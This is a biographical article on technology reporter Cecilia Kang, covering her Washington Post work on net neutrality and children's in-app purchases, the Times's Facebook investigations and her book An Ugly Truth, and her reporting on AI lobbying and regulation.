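# Cecilia Kang: technology policy reporting at the Washington Post and the New York Times

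## Early career and ten years at the Washington Post

Cecilia Kang is an American journalist who covers technology and regulatory policy for the New York Times. She joined the paper in 2015, after about ten years at the Washington Post. She and her Times colleague Sheera Frenkel wrote *An Ugly Truth* (2021), a book about Facebook. Her recent reporting focuses on artificial intelligence and the companies that lobby against its regulation.

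Technology policy reporters cover how lawmakers, regulators and courts deal with technology companies, and how those companies lobby the government. Two federal agencies appear constantly in Kang's work from her years at the Post. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone service, broadband, broadcasting and the use of the airwaves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and, with the Justice Department, antitrust law, which covers monopolies and mergers that reduce competition. The longest-running dispute on the beat was over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not block, slow or favour particular websites or services.

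### From Whitman College to the Post

Kang graduated from Whitman College in Walla Walla, Washington, in 1994 with a degree in English, as Yost reported in *Whitman alum and New York Times reporter Cecilia Kang returns to campus*. At Whitman, she wrote for the student newspaper, the Pioneer. When she returned to give a lecture in March 2011, she told students that the paper "started my journalism career", according to Whitman College's *Cecilia Kang ’94 delivers 2011 Hosokawa Lecture* (2011).

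Kang began her career at AP-Dow Jones, a financial news service, working in New York and then in Seoul. She was its Seoul bureau chief during the Asian financial crisis in 1998, according to Worth's *Cecilia Kang*, a short biography from her time at the Post. She also worked at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer and at the San Jose Mercury News, Silicon Valley's daily paper, where she wrote about technology, economics, race and demographics.

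It is slightly uncertain when Kang joined the Post. Dean Murphy, then the business editor of the Times, gave the year as 2006 in the memo announcing her hiring, which Roush published in *NY Times biz desk hires Kang as tech regulation reporter* (2015). Murphy also wrote that she had covered regulatory, legislative and technology policy at the Post for seven years. In later biographies, WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, credits her with ten years on "technology and business" there, and the Aspen Institute with a decade. The figures are compatible, because ten years is her whole time at the paper, perhaps rounded up, and seven is the part she spent on policy, which she would have begun covering in about 2008.

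By 2011 she was publishing a Post blog, Post Tech, on communications, media and internet policy, alongside her newspaper articles. Murphy listed online privacy, the on-demand economy, education technology and the digital divide (the gap between people with good internet access and people without it) among Kang's subjects. In May 2013 she discussed a Senate investigation of Apple's offshore tax arrangements on the New York public radio station WNYC, one of several appearances listed on the station's *Cecilia Kang* page.

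### Net neutrality and the Comcast ruling

In 2008 the FCC ruled that Comcast, a large internet provider, could not block customers who were using BitTorrent, a service for swapping large files such as films. Comcast agreed to stop, then sued. On 6 April 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Comcast. The FCC had relied on a provision of the Communications Act that lets it take the steps necessary to carry out its functions. The judges held that this provision did not cover how a provider manages its own network, as ABA Journal's *D.C. Circuit Rules Against FCC in Net Neutrality Case* reported. They did not rule on the merits of net neutrality.

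Kang wrote in Post Tech that the FCC now faced "a steep legal challenge" as it tried to change from a regulator of broadcasting and telephones into one that writes rules for the internet. She gave a fuller explanation the same day in a radio interview, Marketplace's *The impact of court’s ruling for Comcast* (2010). She called net neutrality "sort of a horrible word" and explained it from a subscriber's point of view, saying that a video from the website Hulu should arrive with the same quality as a film from Comcast's own on-demand service. She said the decision might be a narrow one between Comcast and the FCC, but it raised the question of whether the agency could regulate internet services at all. The timing was also awkward for the FCC, which had published a national plan a few weeks earlier to bring broadband to 100 million homes within a decade.

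The host, Kai Ryssdal, asked whether Comcast could now charge customers extra to watch Hulu. Kang answered that it technically could, but that this would be very hard in practice because customers would be outraged. She then set out the two sides' positions without saying which she found more persuasive. Verizon and AT&T argued that the internet moved too fast for cumbersome rules and that the government should keep its distance from an industry that created jobs. Consumer groups replied that without "a cop on the beat" providers could degrade services that competed with their own. The interview is typical of the job, which often involves working out how a jurisdictional ruling affects consumers.

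### Children's in-app purchases

In early February 2011 Kang reported that an eight-year-old in Rockville, Maryland, had run up a $1,400 bill with Apple through in-app purchases, which users make inside an app after downloading it. The girl was decorating a mushroom house in Smurfs' Village, a free-to-download iPhone game, and did not realise that the "Smurfberries" she was buying cost real money. Her mother found out when the charges appeared in her e-mail. She complained to Kang that the app "preyed on children" and pointed out that it was labelled as suitable from the age of four.

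The article's opening, which survives in The Fiscal Times' *In-app Purchases in iPad, iPod Kids' Games Touch off Parental Firestorm*, linked this family's bill to a wider business model. In-app purchases had put children's games among the highest-grossing apps on Apple's devices. A wagon of Smurfberries cost $99. Google had introduced the same kind of purchase for Android phones that week.

Svensson (2010) had reported this before Kang in *Kids go on expensive buying sprees in iPhone games*, an Associated Press story of 9 December that described the same game and a four-year-old's bill for $66.88. He also explained that Apple normally asked for a password before a purchase, but not if the owner had entered it for any reason in the previous 15 minutes. If a parent updated an app and then handed over the phone, a child could buy things without a password. Apple told Svensson that its password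 system was adequate.

It was the Post's article, however, that Representative Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited in a letter to the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, on 8 February, as NextTV's *FTC Will Look Into Marketing of 'Free Apps'* reported. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Mark Pryor also wrote, according to TV Technology's *FTC to review in-app purchases*. Two weeks after Markey's letter, Kang reported that Leibowitz had promised to "look closely at the current industry practice". Apple acted before the FTC did. It quickly changed its operating system in response to the February story, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2014), a law firm's newsletter.

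The FTC's cases against the three companies took much longer.

Apple settled with the FTC in January 2014. The FTC alleged that Apple had failed to tell parents that entering a password to approve one purchase also let a child make unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes. Apple had received at least tens of thousands of complaints about children's unauthorised purchases; one parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game Tap Pet Hotel. The company agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to obtain "express, informed consent" before charging anyone for an item in an app. The commissioners approved the settlement three to one.

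Google settled that September and agreed to refund at least $19 million. Ramirez (2014) explained in *Opening Remarks of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez* that from 2011 until late 2012 children could buy items in apps from Google's store without a password. Google then added a password prompt, but it did not mention a charge, and entering the password allowed more purchases for 30 minutes. Google's staff referred to "family fraud" and "friendly fraud" as a leading source of refund requests.

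Amazon went to court, where a judge found that it had broken the law but refused the FTC's request for an order against similar conduct in future. Both sides appealed, then dropped their appeals in 2017, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC, Amazon to Withdraw Appeals, Paving Way for Consumer Refunds*. Amazon began offering refunds that May, and the FTC (2017) announced that more than $70 million in charges might be eligible. This figure counts charges for which customers could request refunds, whereas Apple and Google had each guaranteed a minimum payment, so the three sums are not directly comparable.

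How much of this did Kang's reporting bring about? Murphy wrote in his memo that her series "spurred an FTC investigation", the charges against all three companies and a tightening of the rules. A later biography, the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Cecilia Kang*, repeats the claim in a shorter form. The evidence for the first link is good. Markey said in February 2011 that he had written to the FTC after the Post "first broke this story", in a statement that International Business Times carried, and Leibowitz's promise came in reply to him. When Apple settled three years later, Senator Ed Markey's office (2014) again mentioned the Post's report alongside his letter. (He was wrong about "first", given the Associated Press story.)

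The evidence that Kang's reporting led to the FTC's three cases is weaker. The FTC's announcement of the Apple settlement mentions consumers' complaints but not the press, and Perl (2014), in *FTC reaches Settlement with Apple on In-App Purchases*, attributes the case to parents' complaints to the agency. Those complaints might well have led to an investigation without any newspaper coverage. The Amazon charges at issue date from November 2011 onwards, months after Kang's first article, so that article cannot have uncovered them. The record does support the claim that her story prompted members of Congress to write to the FTC, and that the FTC publicly committed to a review as a result. Only the agency's staff could say whether the three cases would have followed anyway.

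### The "super WiFi" story of 2013

Kang's most heavily criticised article for the Post came out on 3 February 2013 and ran on the front page. It began, "The federal government wants to create super WiFi networks across the nation," and described networks so powerful that people could make calls and use the internet without a monthly cellphone bill. Kang wrote that, if all went as planned, free access would reach nearly every metropolitan area. She also reported that the wireless industry was lobbying against the idea, while Google and Microsoft were lobbying for it.

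The FCC had made a more modest proposal, to leave some of the television airwaves unlicensed so that anybody could use them without buying a licence, as people already do with home WiFi. Television stations held more of the airwaves than they needed after the switch to digital broadcasting, and a 2012 law let them give up some of their frequencies for a share of the proceeds when the government auctioned them, mostly to mobile phone companies. The unlicensed part would include television channels unused in a given area (the "white spaces"), the narrow guard bands that prevent interference between licensed users, and Channel 37. Somebody would still have to build a network on those frequencies, connect it to the internet and pay for it. For *No, Virginia, the Federal Government Isn’t Going to Provide Super WiFi Service*, Chong checked the FCC chairman's statement on the auction and found no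 mention of government networks or free service.

Other outlets repeated the story within hours, often with bolder headlines. Jon Brodkin of the technology site Ars Technica, its most persistent critic, told the radio programme *On the Media* that "the entire thing is basically false" because the FCC was not creating any networks. In *The Real Story Behind 'Super WiFi' And The Fight Over Spectrum* (2013), Techdirt added that the plan was old news, since the site had first written about a version of it in 2004. Kang told the technology writer Karl Bode that new comments to the FCC from companies on both sides had prompted her article. Techdirt replied that the comments mostly concerned how to run the auction and contained little new.

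The lobbying fight, at least, was real. The FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, had warned of a "nascent war on Wi-Fi" in October 2012, according to an NPR analysis on GBH's website (2013), and Republicans in Congress wanted to sell more of the airwaves and leave less of them open. But Gigi Sohn, who ran the consumer group Public Knowledge, told NPR that phone companies "desperately need Wi-Fi" to take traffic off their crowded networks.

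Some advocates of open airwaves partly defended Kang. EFF (2013), the digital rights group, rejected the idea of a government network but agreed with the Post that more unlicensed space would make better wireless networks possible. Harold Feld, a telecommunications lawyer, went further in an essay excerpted by Community Networks, arguing that free public WiFi of the kind she described would follow if the FCC set aside enough contiguous frequencies. But Feld was predicting what others might build, while Kang's opening sentence had attributed the plan to the government.

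Kang then wrote "Five things to know about 'free' public Wi-Fi", explaining that the FCC would not build networks and that any networks might not be free. She made the same point in a five-minute Post video, according to Stop the Cap!'s *Reports of “Free Nationwide Wi-Fi” Network are Overhyped*. Brodkin disliked what appears to be the same video because its host opened by asking viewers to imagine WiFi they did not have to pay for. He found Kang "genuinely nice" and eager to set the record straight, but objected that the original article stayed online unchanged and other outlets kept linking to it. Techdirt's *Why Hasn't The Washington Post Admitted That It Totally Screwed Up* agreed that all five points were accurate and said they belonged in the first article.

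The paper never conceded an error to its critics. Its ombudsman told Brodkin that the FCC had confirmed the story, but Brodkin's contacts at the agency denied confirming it. Kang and her editors declined interview requests from *On the Media*, and the programme received a one-sentence statement, "The Washington Post stands by our story." The critics were right on the central point, and a correction would have done the paper little harm. The story was also one article in roughly ten years of work, and Techdirt wrote in an otherwise severe post that Kang "normally does good work".

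### The move to the New York Times

Murphy announced Kang's hiring on 2 October 2015, when Kang was the Post's senior technology correspondent. Neil Irwin, a Times journalist who had worked with her at the Post, called her "a stone-cold pro" and attributed her command of the beat to subject knowledge, sources and hard work.

The new job combined technology, media and telecommunications, subjects that newspapers often divide among several desks. Murphy wrote that the three were converging and that the consequences were nowhere more pressing than in Washington. Kang would be based there from November, reporting to the paper's technology editors in the business section and working closely with the media desk and the Washington bureau.

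## The New York Times, Facebook and An Ugly Truth

### From telecoms to platforms

At the Times, Kang at first covered much the same companies as she had at the Post. In September 2016 she wrote about an FCC plan that would let people stop renting set-top boxes from their cable companies. The industry had lobbied hard against it, but Kang reported that the biggest threat came from Jessica Rosenworcel, one of the agency's three Democratic commissioners, who held the deciding vote and had doubts about the plan. The Benton Institute, a communications policy group, summarised this article and many others from these years. It lists only Kang as the author, though some of the articles may have had co-authors.

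The biggest telecoms story that autumn was AT&T's $85.4 billion bid for Time Warner, the owner of CNN. Kang examined the lobbying operation that would try to win approval for the merger in Washington. AT&T had nearly 100 registered lobbyists on retainer in 2016, including former members of Congress. Its employees and political action committee had given money to 374 of the 435 members of the House and 85 of the 100 senators in that election cycle. The Center for Responsive Politics, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted more than $11.3 million in donations since 2015, four times as much as Verizon's. AT&T had also spent decades building alliances with local officials and nonprofit groups, particularly in black and Hispanic communities, and Kang expected it to ask them for support again. These figures show the company's reach, but not whether the money changed anyone's mind. Kang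 called the merger a test of how much influence AT&T still had.

Kang returned to the merger in 2017. She reported that AT&T presented itself in Washington as an underdog that needed Time Warner to compete with the powerful cable companies, but behaved like an incumbent elsewhere. It had sued in Nashville and Louisville to make it harder for rival broadband providers to use utility poles, and had pushed for laws in Missouri, Tennessee and North Carolina to block broadband networks run by towns. Antitrust experts told her that such conduct could make the government's review tougher, though they still expected approval. The Justice Department sued to block the merger that November and lost in court the following year.

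Kang reported that Ajit Pai, President Trump's choice as FCC chairman, took about a dozen actions in one week soon after his appointment, many of them buried on the agency's website without an announcement. He stopped nine companies from offering discounted broadband to poor households, dropped an effort to hold down the price of prison phone calls and took a first step against the net neutrality rules. In March 2017 Congress overturned FCC rules that would have required broadband providers to ask permission before collecting data on customers' online activity. The vote was 50 to 48 in the Senate and 215 to 205 in the House. Kang wrote that these policy reversals would have received far more attention in a normal news cycle.

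Kang's move towards covering the internet platforms had begun a few months earlier, with false articles about Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in northwest Washington. In late October 2016 the articles began to claim that the restaurant was the headquarters of a child-trafficking ring led by Hillary Clinton, and they spread on Facebook, Twitter and other sites. That December Edgar Welch, a 28-year-old father of two, drove about six hours from North Carolina to investigate and fired a rifle at the restaurant. Nobody was hurt. Kang reported that the Times, the Post and the fact-checking site Snopes had already exposed the stories as false, and that the debunking had made the conspiracy theories grow. The subject was unusual for a reporter who covered regulators, because no federal agency was responsible for false articles and the platforms themselves set whatever limits existed.

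### "Delay, Deny and Deflect"

*Delay, Deny and Deflect* (2018) investigated how Facebook's leaders had handled three years of scandals. It appeared online on 14 November and on the front page the next day. Sheera Frenkel, Nicholas Confessore, Kang, Matthew Rosenberg and Jack Nicas shared the byline, without a breakdown of their individual contributions. They interviewed more than 50 people, including Facebook executives, lawmakers and lobbyists, most of whom spoke anonymously. They concluded that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had ignored warning signs in their pursuit of growth and then tried to conceal them from the public.

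The longest part of the reporting concerned Russia. In the spring of 2016, Facebook's security staff noticed that Russian hackers seemed to be probing the accounts of people connected to the presidential campaigns. Alex Stamos, the security chief, told the company's general counsel and later had a team investigate further. When he briefed Zuckerberg and Sandberg that December, Sandberg was angry that he had investigated without approval, which she said exposed the company legally. She and Zuckerberg still expanded his work.

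The team then wanted to publish its findings. Joel Kaplan, a Republican and a vice president for public policy, warned that Republicans would accuse Facebook of siding with Democrats. Sandberg backed Kaplan, and the paper Facebook released in April 2017 never mentioned Russia. In September Stamos told members of the board that the company had still not contained the problem. "You threw us under the bus!" Sandberg yelled at him the next day. Facebook's first public disclosure that month covered about $100,000 of Russian advertising. By the end of October the company had acknowledged that close to 126 million people had seen Russian posts.

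The article also covered lobbying, Kang's usual subject. Facebook had hired Definers Public Affairs, a consultancy founded by veterans of Republican presidential campaigns, to monitor press coverage, and expanded the firm's work in October 2017. A website affiliated with Definers published dozens of articles attacking Google and Apple, and larger conservative outlets picked up some of them. Definers said that a third technology company paid for its work on Apple. In the summer of 2018, Definers gave reporters a document that cast George Soros, the liberal financier, as the hidden force behind a broad movement against Facebook. Definers urged the reporters to look into his financial ties to members of Freedom from Facebook, a coalition that wanted the company broken up.

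The tactic was inflammatory because Soros is a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. A month before the document circulated, a Facebook official had complained to the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, about a protest sign that showed Zuckerberg and Sandberg, who are both Jewish, as two heads of an octopus.

Facebook responded the next day with *New York Times Update* (2018), a list of alleged inaccuracies. The company denied that it had been slow to investigate Russian activity "at every turn" and said that nobody had discouraged Stamos after the election, as he had confirmed on Twitter. It said it had left Russia out of the April paper because the US Director of National Intelligence was better placed to name the source, and that a footnote had cited the government's report. It also denied ever asking Definers to write articles on its behalf or spread misinformation.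 Facebook said Definers had encouraged journalists to look into the coalition's funding to show that the campaign was not spontaneous, and that calling this an antisemitic attack was "reprehensible and untrue".

Much of this reply disputed motives rather than events. Facebook agreed that it had detected Russian threats before the election, that the paper did not name Russia and that Definers had worked on the coalition's funding. It also ended its contract with Definers. Zuckerberg told reporters that he had not known about the firm and that such tactics were "not the kind of thing we want to be involved with here", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg responds to criticism after major New York Times story* (2018).

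More admissions followed within about two weeks. In a memo excerpted in Axios' *Facebook admission caps year from hell* (2018), Elliot Schrage, the outgoing head of communications and policy, took responsibility for hiring Definers and confirmed that Facebook had told the firm to work on Soros. Sandberg wrote that she had not remembered the name Definers when she read the Times article, but that a check had found it in a few emails she had received. The Times then reported that Sandberg had asked her staff to find out whether Soros was betting against Facebook's shares. Meyer (2018) noted in *Facebook Researched George Soros on Sheryl Sandberg’s Orders, Says Report* that the company had confirmed this to other outlets.

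The Definers findings held up well. The best argument on Facebook's side was about how much they mattered. Allysia Finley of the Wall Street Journal's editorial board, whom Axios quoted, wrote that hiring public relations firms to challenge opponents' credibility was standard business practice.

The article was part of a year of Times reporting on Facebook that won several awards. The newspaper's staff won the George Polk Award for National Reporting (Long Island University, *LIU Announces Winners of 70th Annual George Polk Awards in Journalism*). The staff, with contributions from Carole Cadwalladr of the Guardian and the Observer, was also a finalist for the 2019 Pulitzer Prize for National Reporting, which the Wall Street Journal won. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* (2019) lists an article of 15 November 2018 among the nominated work. Only the 2019 Gerald Loeb Award, a business journalism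 prize, named Kang personally, as one of ten reporters who won the Investigative award for "Facebook, Disinformation and Privacy" (UCLA Anderson, 2019).

### Writing the book

Kang told the Vineyard Gazette (2021), a Massachusetts newspaper, that the "huge response" to the 2018 article led to *An Ugly Truth: Inside Facebook's Battle for Domination*, which Harper published on 13 July 2021. She and Frenkel wanted to get beyond the daily scandals to the leadership, technology and business model that connected them.

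Kang and Frenkel divided the work mostly by sources. Kang was in Washington and knew regulatory policy, and Frenkel was in San Francisco and specialised in cybersecurity. Frenkel said in the Irish Times' *Delay, deny, deflect* that whoever had the better sources for a chapter took the lead in writing it, and that they wrote many others together. Facebook's policy staff would tell Kang one thing about a meeting and its technical staff would tell Frenkel another, and the reporters realised that the two sides did not know they had disagreed.

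Kang and Frenkel spent over 1,000 hours interviewing more than 400 people and obtained unpublished emails and memos, according to Kirkus Reviews' review of *An Ugly Truth*. Kang said every scene rested on more than one source. In Hendrix (2021), *Talking About An Ugly Truth with Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang*, she added that they had spent months checking hundreds of points with Facebook before publication. Zuckerberg and Sandberg did not give interviews. Kirkus Reviews reported that the two executives first agreed to take part but later said they had "no interest in participating".

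The title comes from an internal memo by Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president. He wrote that the "ugly truth" was a belief that anything allowing the company to "connect more people more often is de facto good". Yost quoted the memo's examples of possible harm: someone might die after exposure to bullies, or in a terrorist attack coordinated with Facebook's tools. "And still we connect people," Bosworth wrote. He later said he had meant to provoke debate.

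### Growth against the mission

Facebook's stated mission was to make the world "more open and connected". The central argument of *An Ugly Truth* is that the company's pursuit of growth and profit repeatedly harmed the people it was connecting. Kang and Frenkel had expected to write what Kang called "sort of a Frankenstein's monster story", about a creation that escaped its maker's control. They concluded instead that many of the problems came from deliberate decisions about how to build the business and design the technology.

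Facebook sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it earns more when people stay longer and react more often. It also learns more about users from each reaction, comment and search, which makes its advertising more valuable. Its algorithms therefore promote posts that hold attention, and Frenkel told Hendrix that the most emotive posts are often those that make people angry. False stories and conspiracy theories do well as a result. Fixing this costs money and may reduce engagement. Kang said that Facebook never expanded its safety and privacy precautions as fast as it added users.

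*Why Facebook can never fix itself* (Hao, 2021) opens with an early episode in which a Facebook engineer wanted to know why a woman he had dated was not answering his messages. He looked up her profile on the company's internal systems, where he could see her politics, her lifestyle and even her current location. Facebook fired him and 51 other employees for abusing their access, but it had given that access to every employee, whatever their job or seniority.

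Stamos's team had filed reports on Russian activity for months before the election. Kang told the Vineyard Gazette that the reports "just stalled" with the general counsel and the vice president of public affairs, who felt the evidence was too thin to take further. Kang questioned why anyone would keep something so new and alarming from the chief executive. Her explanation was that Facebook did not reward people for bringing bad news to the top. She paraphrased one person in the book as saying, "You don't have to act on what you don't disclose."

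The longest episode concerns Donald Trump's posts. In December 2015, as a candidate, he called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. Kang said that this broke Facebook's rules on hate speech and that the company gave him an exemption, which grew into a general policy of leaving politicians' posts up as newsworthy. In its 2018 reply to the Times, however, Facebook said that the comments had not violated its standards. By 2020 Facebook's security team was well prepared for foreign interference, but Trump was telling followers not to trust the voting system. Frenkel said that Facebook would have removed some of these claims had an ordinary user posted them. After the election the company took down some "Stop the Steal" groups and left others up, while its own experts warned that anger was getting out of control. Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

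These episodes are good evidence of what executives knew and how they made decisions, but weaker evidence for Kang's larger claim, in the Irish Times interview, that Facebook had built something that would "inevitably result in where we are today". Interviews with insiders cannot measure how much of the country's polarisation or vaccine refusal the platform caused. When Hendrix raised the missing data, Frenkel replied that employees who asked for resources to investigate such questions had often not received them.

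*An Ugly Truth* does not portray Facebook's leaders as indifferent. Frenkel told Hendrix that critics went too far when they accused Zuckerberg and Sandberg of not caring, and that executives had reportedly wept over the violence in Myanmar, where hate speech had spread on Facebook.

### Reception

Trade reviewers praised the reporting in *An Ugly Truth*. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star and called it "thorough, high-caliber investigative reporting". Publishers Weekly (2021) found the less familiar stories the most gripping, such as the one about Sonya Ahuja, Facebook's "rat catcher", who tracked down a contract worker who had leaked a memo. Air Mail's reviewer was less enthusiastic, calling the book "a decent stab" at a definitive history. Lawfare, a site on law and security, later listed it among the better books on Facebook.

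The Washington Free Beacon's *Connection Failure* was the most hostile review. The conservative site complained that the book made too many accusations to form a coherent critique. For example, it said, Frenkel and Kang blamed the News Feed for spreading partisanship and misinformation, but also attacked Facebook for promoting Groups, which let people escape the News Feed. The review also alleged a political double standard, saying the book treated Sandberg's large donations to Hillary Clinton as a public relations problem but a Facebook executive's attendance at Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearing as a crisis for the whole company. Above all, it accused Frenkel and Kang of wanting experts to protect the public from false beliefs, which it said Facebook was already trying and failing to do.

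The complaint about Groups is the easiest to answer, since Facebook could have promoted both products to keep people engaged, and engagement is the book's real target. The last objection is harder to answer, because if people have always believed false things, a better-run Facebook might not change much. Even so, the Free Beacon found the book's criticism of the idea that "connection" is good in itself convincing, and it quoted the Bosworth memo as an accurate statement of the company's mission.

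Facebook's response was brief, and Hendrix described it as almost boilerplate. The company counted *An Ugly Truth* as one of 367 books about it, disputed some of the incidents, and denied any rift between Zuckerberg and Sandberg, whose growing distance is a main thread of the book. Kang said that Facebook had called the book's sources disgruntled, and she disagreed. She said many of them liked their work and had talked because they wanted to correct something they thought was wrong.

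The Sunday Times also wrote, in an otherwise admiring review, that the information came from "mostly disgruntled former Facebook staff". The British publisher, Little, Brown, reprinted that line to promote the book. Frenkel told Hendrix that the vast majority of the 400 people still worked at Facebook. Most of the sources are anonymous, so readers cannot check which account is right.

### Regulation and the Meta trial

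In her 2010 interview on net neutrality, Kang set out both sides without giving her own opinion. She was more open about her views after the book. Speaking at Whitman College on 10 September 2021, she said that "understanding the business is empowering". In an interview with the student newspaper afterwards, which Yost reported, she said of regulation that "the focus should be on the designs of the actual apps" and on the algorithms that amplify harmful content, not on which kinds of speech to allow.

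This position follows from the book's argument and avoids asking the government to decide what people may say, but somebody would still have to define "harmful" unless the rule restricted all amplification. Kang had acknowledged this difficulty to Hendrix a month earlier, when she said that Congress would find it very hard to act on the Capitol attack without curbing speech in ways that some Americans would not accept. She suggested that companies might agree on narrow, "scalpel-like" standards for violent speech, which would not necessarily be written into law.

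That autumn Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released tens of thousands of internal documents. Kang said in WNYC's *Whistleblower Exposes Facebook's Prioritization of Profit Over People* that change could come only from outside the company, because Zuckerberg considered the criticism misguided. She also reported that whistle-blowers had filed at least nine complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees public companies, alleging that Facebook had misled its investors.

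By then the platforms dominated her beat, as later summaries by the Benton Institute show. She covered an antitrust suit against Google by more than 30 states and a $391.5 million settlement over its tracking of users' locations. When Europe approved new technology laws, she contrasted its three major efforts on privacy, market dominance and harmful content with the lack of progress in Washington. She also reported on a House hearing at which Republicans spent more than three hours criticising Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, for suing and investigating technology companies.

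The FTC's case against Facebook, by then called Meta, went to trial in Washington in April 2025, and Kang covered it for the Times. The agency argued that the company had illegally protected a monopoly by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Meta answered that it faced strong competition from TikTok and YouTube. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had not proved that the company had a monopoly now, whatever power it had held in the past. *An Ugly Truth*, as quoted by Publishers Weekly, had described a "powerful monopoly", but the evidence at trial did not persuade the judge that Meta was one in 2025.

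## Reporting on AI regulation and lobbying since ChatGPT

OpenAI, a San Francisco start-up, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and artificial intelligence soon became a main subject of Kang's reporting. Lawmakers who had failed to agree on rules for Facebook understood AI even less, and they again relied on the companies selling the technology to explain how it worked. Unlike Facebook in its early years, the AI companies said in 2023 that they wanted regulation.

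### Congress and Sam Altman

Kang and Adam Satariano, a Times reporter in London, published "As A.I. Booms, Lawmakers Struggle to Understand the Technology" on 3 March 2023. The opening, quoted in New Savanna's *How can Congress legislate about AI if they don't know* (2023), described two Democrats who were worried about the technology. Ted Lieu of California had written that ChatGPT's ability to mimic human writers left him "freaked out". Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts had called for regulation in a one-minute speech that a chatbot wrote for him. The reporters found that few of their colleagues in Congress were doing anything and that nobody had proposed a bill to protect individuals from the technology.

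Kang covered the Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified. She contrasted its mood with that of the antagonistic hearings Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos had faced. Altman largely agreed with the senators that AI needed regulation, saying, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

According to the abridged version of Kang's article in the Deccan Herald, he proposed safety regulations, tests that models must pass before release, and a new agency to license the development of large AI models. Gary Marcus, a professor and frequent critic of the industry who testified beside him, had suggested a similar agency.

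The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, asked Congress for narrower rules that would cover particular uses of AI while "not regulating the technology itself", O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. The industry was therefore already divided over regulation at the hearing that made Altman its public face. O'Brien also saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

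That week Kang was a guest on Hard Fork, the Times's technology podcast. The episode, *Mr. Altman Goes to Washington + Casey Goes on This American Life*, dealt with whether Congress would act after so many earlier proposals to regulate technology had failed. Kang's reporting over the next few months gave little reason to expect that it would.

She looked next at how Altman had become so popular in Washington. *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023), published on 7 June, described a lobbying campaign that had begun weeks after ChatGPT's release. Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, Vice President Kamala Harris and some cabinet members. The night before the hearing, Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted a dinner at the Capitol where Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to 60 House members. He asked it to write a bill naming a post office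 after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. The next day he testified for three hours, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee and had dinner with more than a dozen senators at a steakhouse.

OpenAI's lobbying operation was smaller than the one Kang had described at AT&T in 2016. The company had a policy team of about five people, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did much of the lobbying himself. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, also helped. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Kang that he and Altman commented on drafts of each other's memos and blog posts, and that the two companies had coordinated their messages before a White House meeting in May.

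Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing, praised Altman, saying that other witnesses brought talking points but Altman "is having a conversation". Josh Hawley, the panel's senior Republican, did not want to be "too laudatory" of Altman's company "just yet". Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, said in the article that Altman was a stakeholder as well as an expert, and cautioned that licensing and testing could benefit established companies such as OpenAI.

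Schaake's point explains why lawmakers needed to learn about AI from people besides Altman. Licensing may still be a good idea, since a rule can help the company that proposes it and also protect the public. Altman may also have been sincere, since he had called for government regulation of the most powerful AI tools as early as 2015, when he co-founded OpenAI. Kang's account of his access is solid, because most of it came on the record from the lawmakers he met and from company officials.

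### Governments fall behind

By December the attention had not led to a law in the United States, and Kang and Satariano examined why in *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.’s Harms* (2023), published on the 6th. Much of the article was about the European Union, which had been the first to start work on AI regulation.

In 2018 the EU appointed 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers to advise it on AI. In 2020 its policymakers decided to regulate the uses of AI and mostly leave the underlying technology alone. Their draft law of April 2021, the AI Act, therefore focused on "high risk" uses such as law enforcement, school admissions and hiring. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the European Commission, said he had returned 20 pages of comments on a draft. He told the reporters that a use didn't count if it wasn't on the high-risk list, and that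 the list left out ChatGPT and most other AI systems.

The release of ChatGPT 19 months later exposed the weakness of this approach. People can use a chatbot to write a poem, a job rejection or propaganda, so a law organised around specific uses may not cover the model behind them all. European governments disagreed about how to fill the gap, and by October 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models because they feared the rules would hold back their own start-ups.

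Part of the problem in Washington was a lack of expertise. Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, said of his colleagues and himself, "We're not experts." Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, had given tutorials to Congress for years, usually to a few aides, but after ChatGPT he spoke to packed rooms.

Microsoft and Google together had 169 lobbyists in the first half of 2023, many of whom discussed AI legislation with lawmakers and the White House, according to lobbying disclosures. OpenAI registered its first three lobbyists. The White House asked Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft their own safety commitments, a process Smith called "brilliant". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told Microsoft to add more promises to its suggestions. The final commitments included testing by outside overseers, which most of the companies were already doing.

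International efforts went no better. In May 2023 the EU's digital policy chief, Margrethe Vestager, announced that Europe and the United States would publish a shared code of conduct "within weeks", but months later it had not appeared. In November, 28 countries discussed AI's risks at a summit hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park and agreed on a 12-paragraph statement. Kang and Satariano concluded that the talks "produced a deal to keep talking".

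The article had warned that disputes among European lawmakers were putting the AI Act at risk, but negotiators reached a deal two days after it was published. The deal included duties for the makers of general-purpose models. The reporters were right to expect the law to take at least 18 months to come into effect, as the duties for those models began to apply in August 2025.

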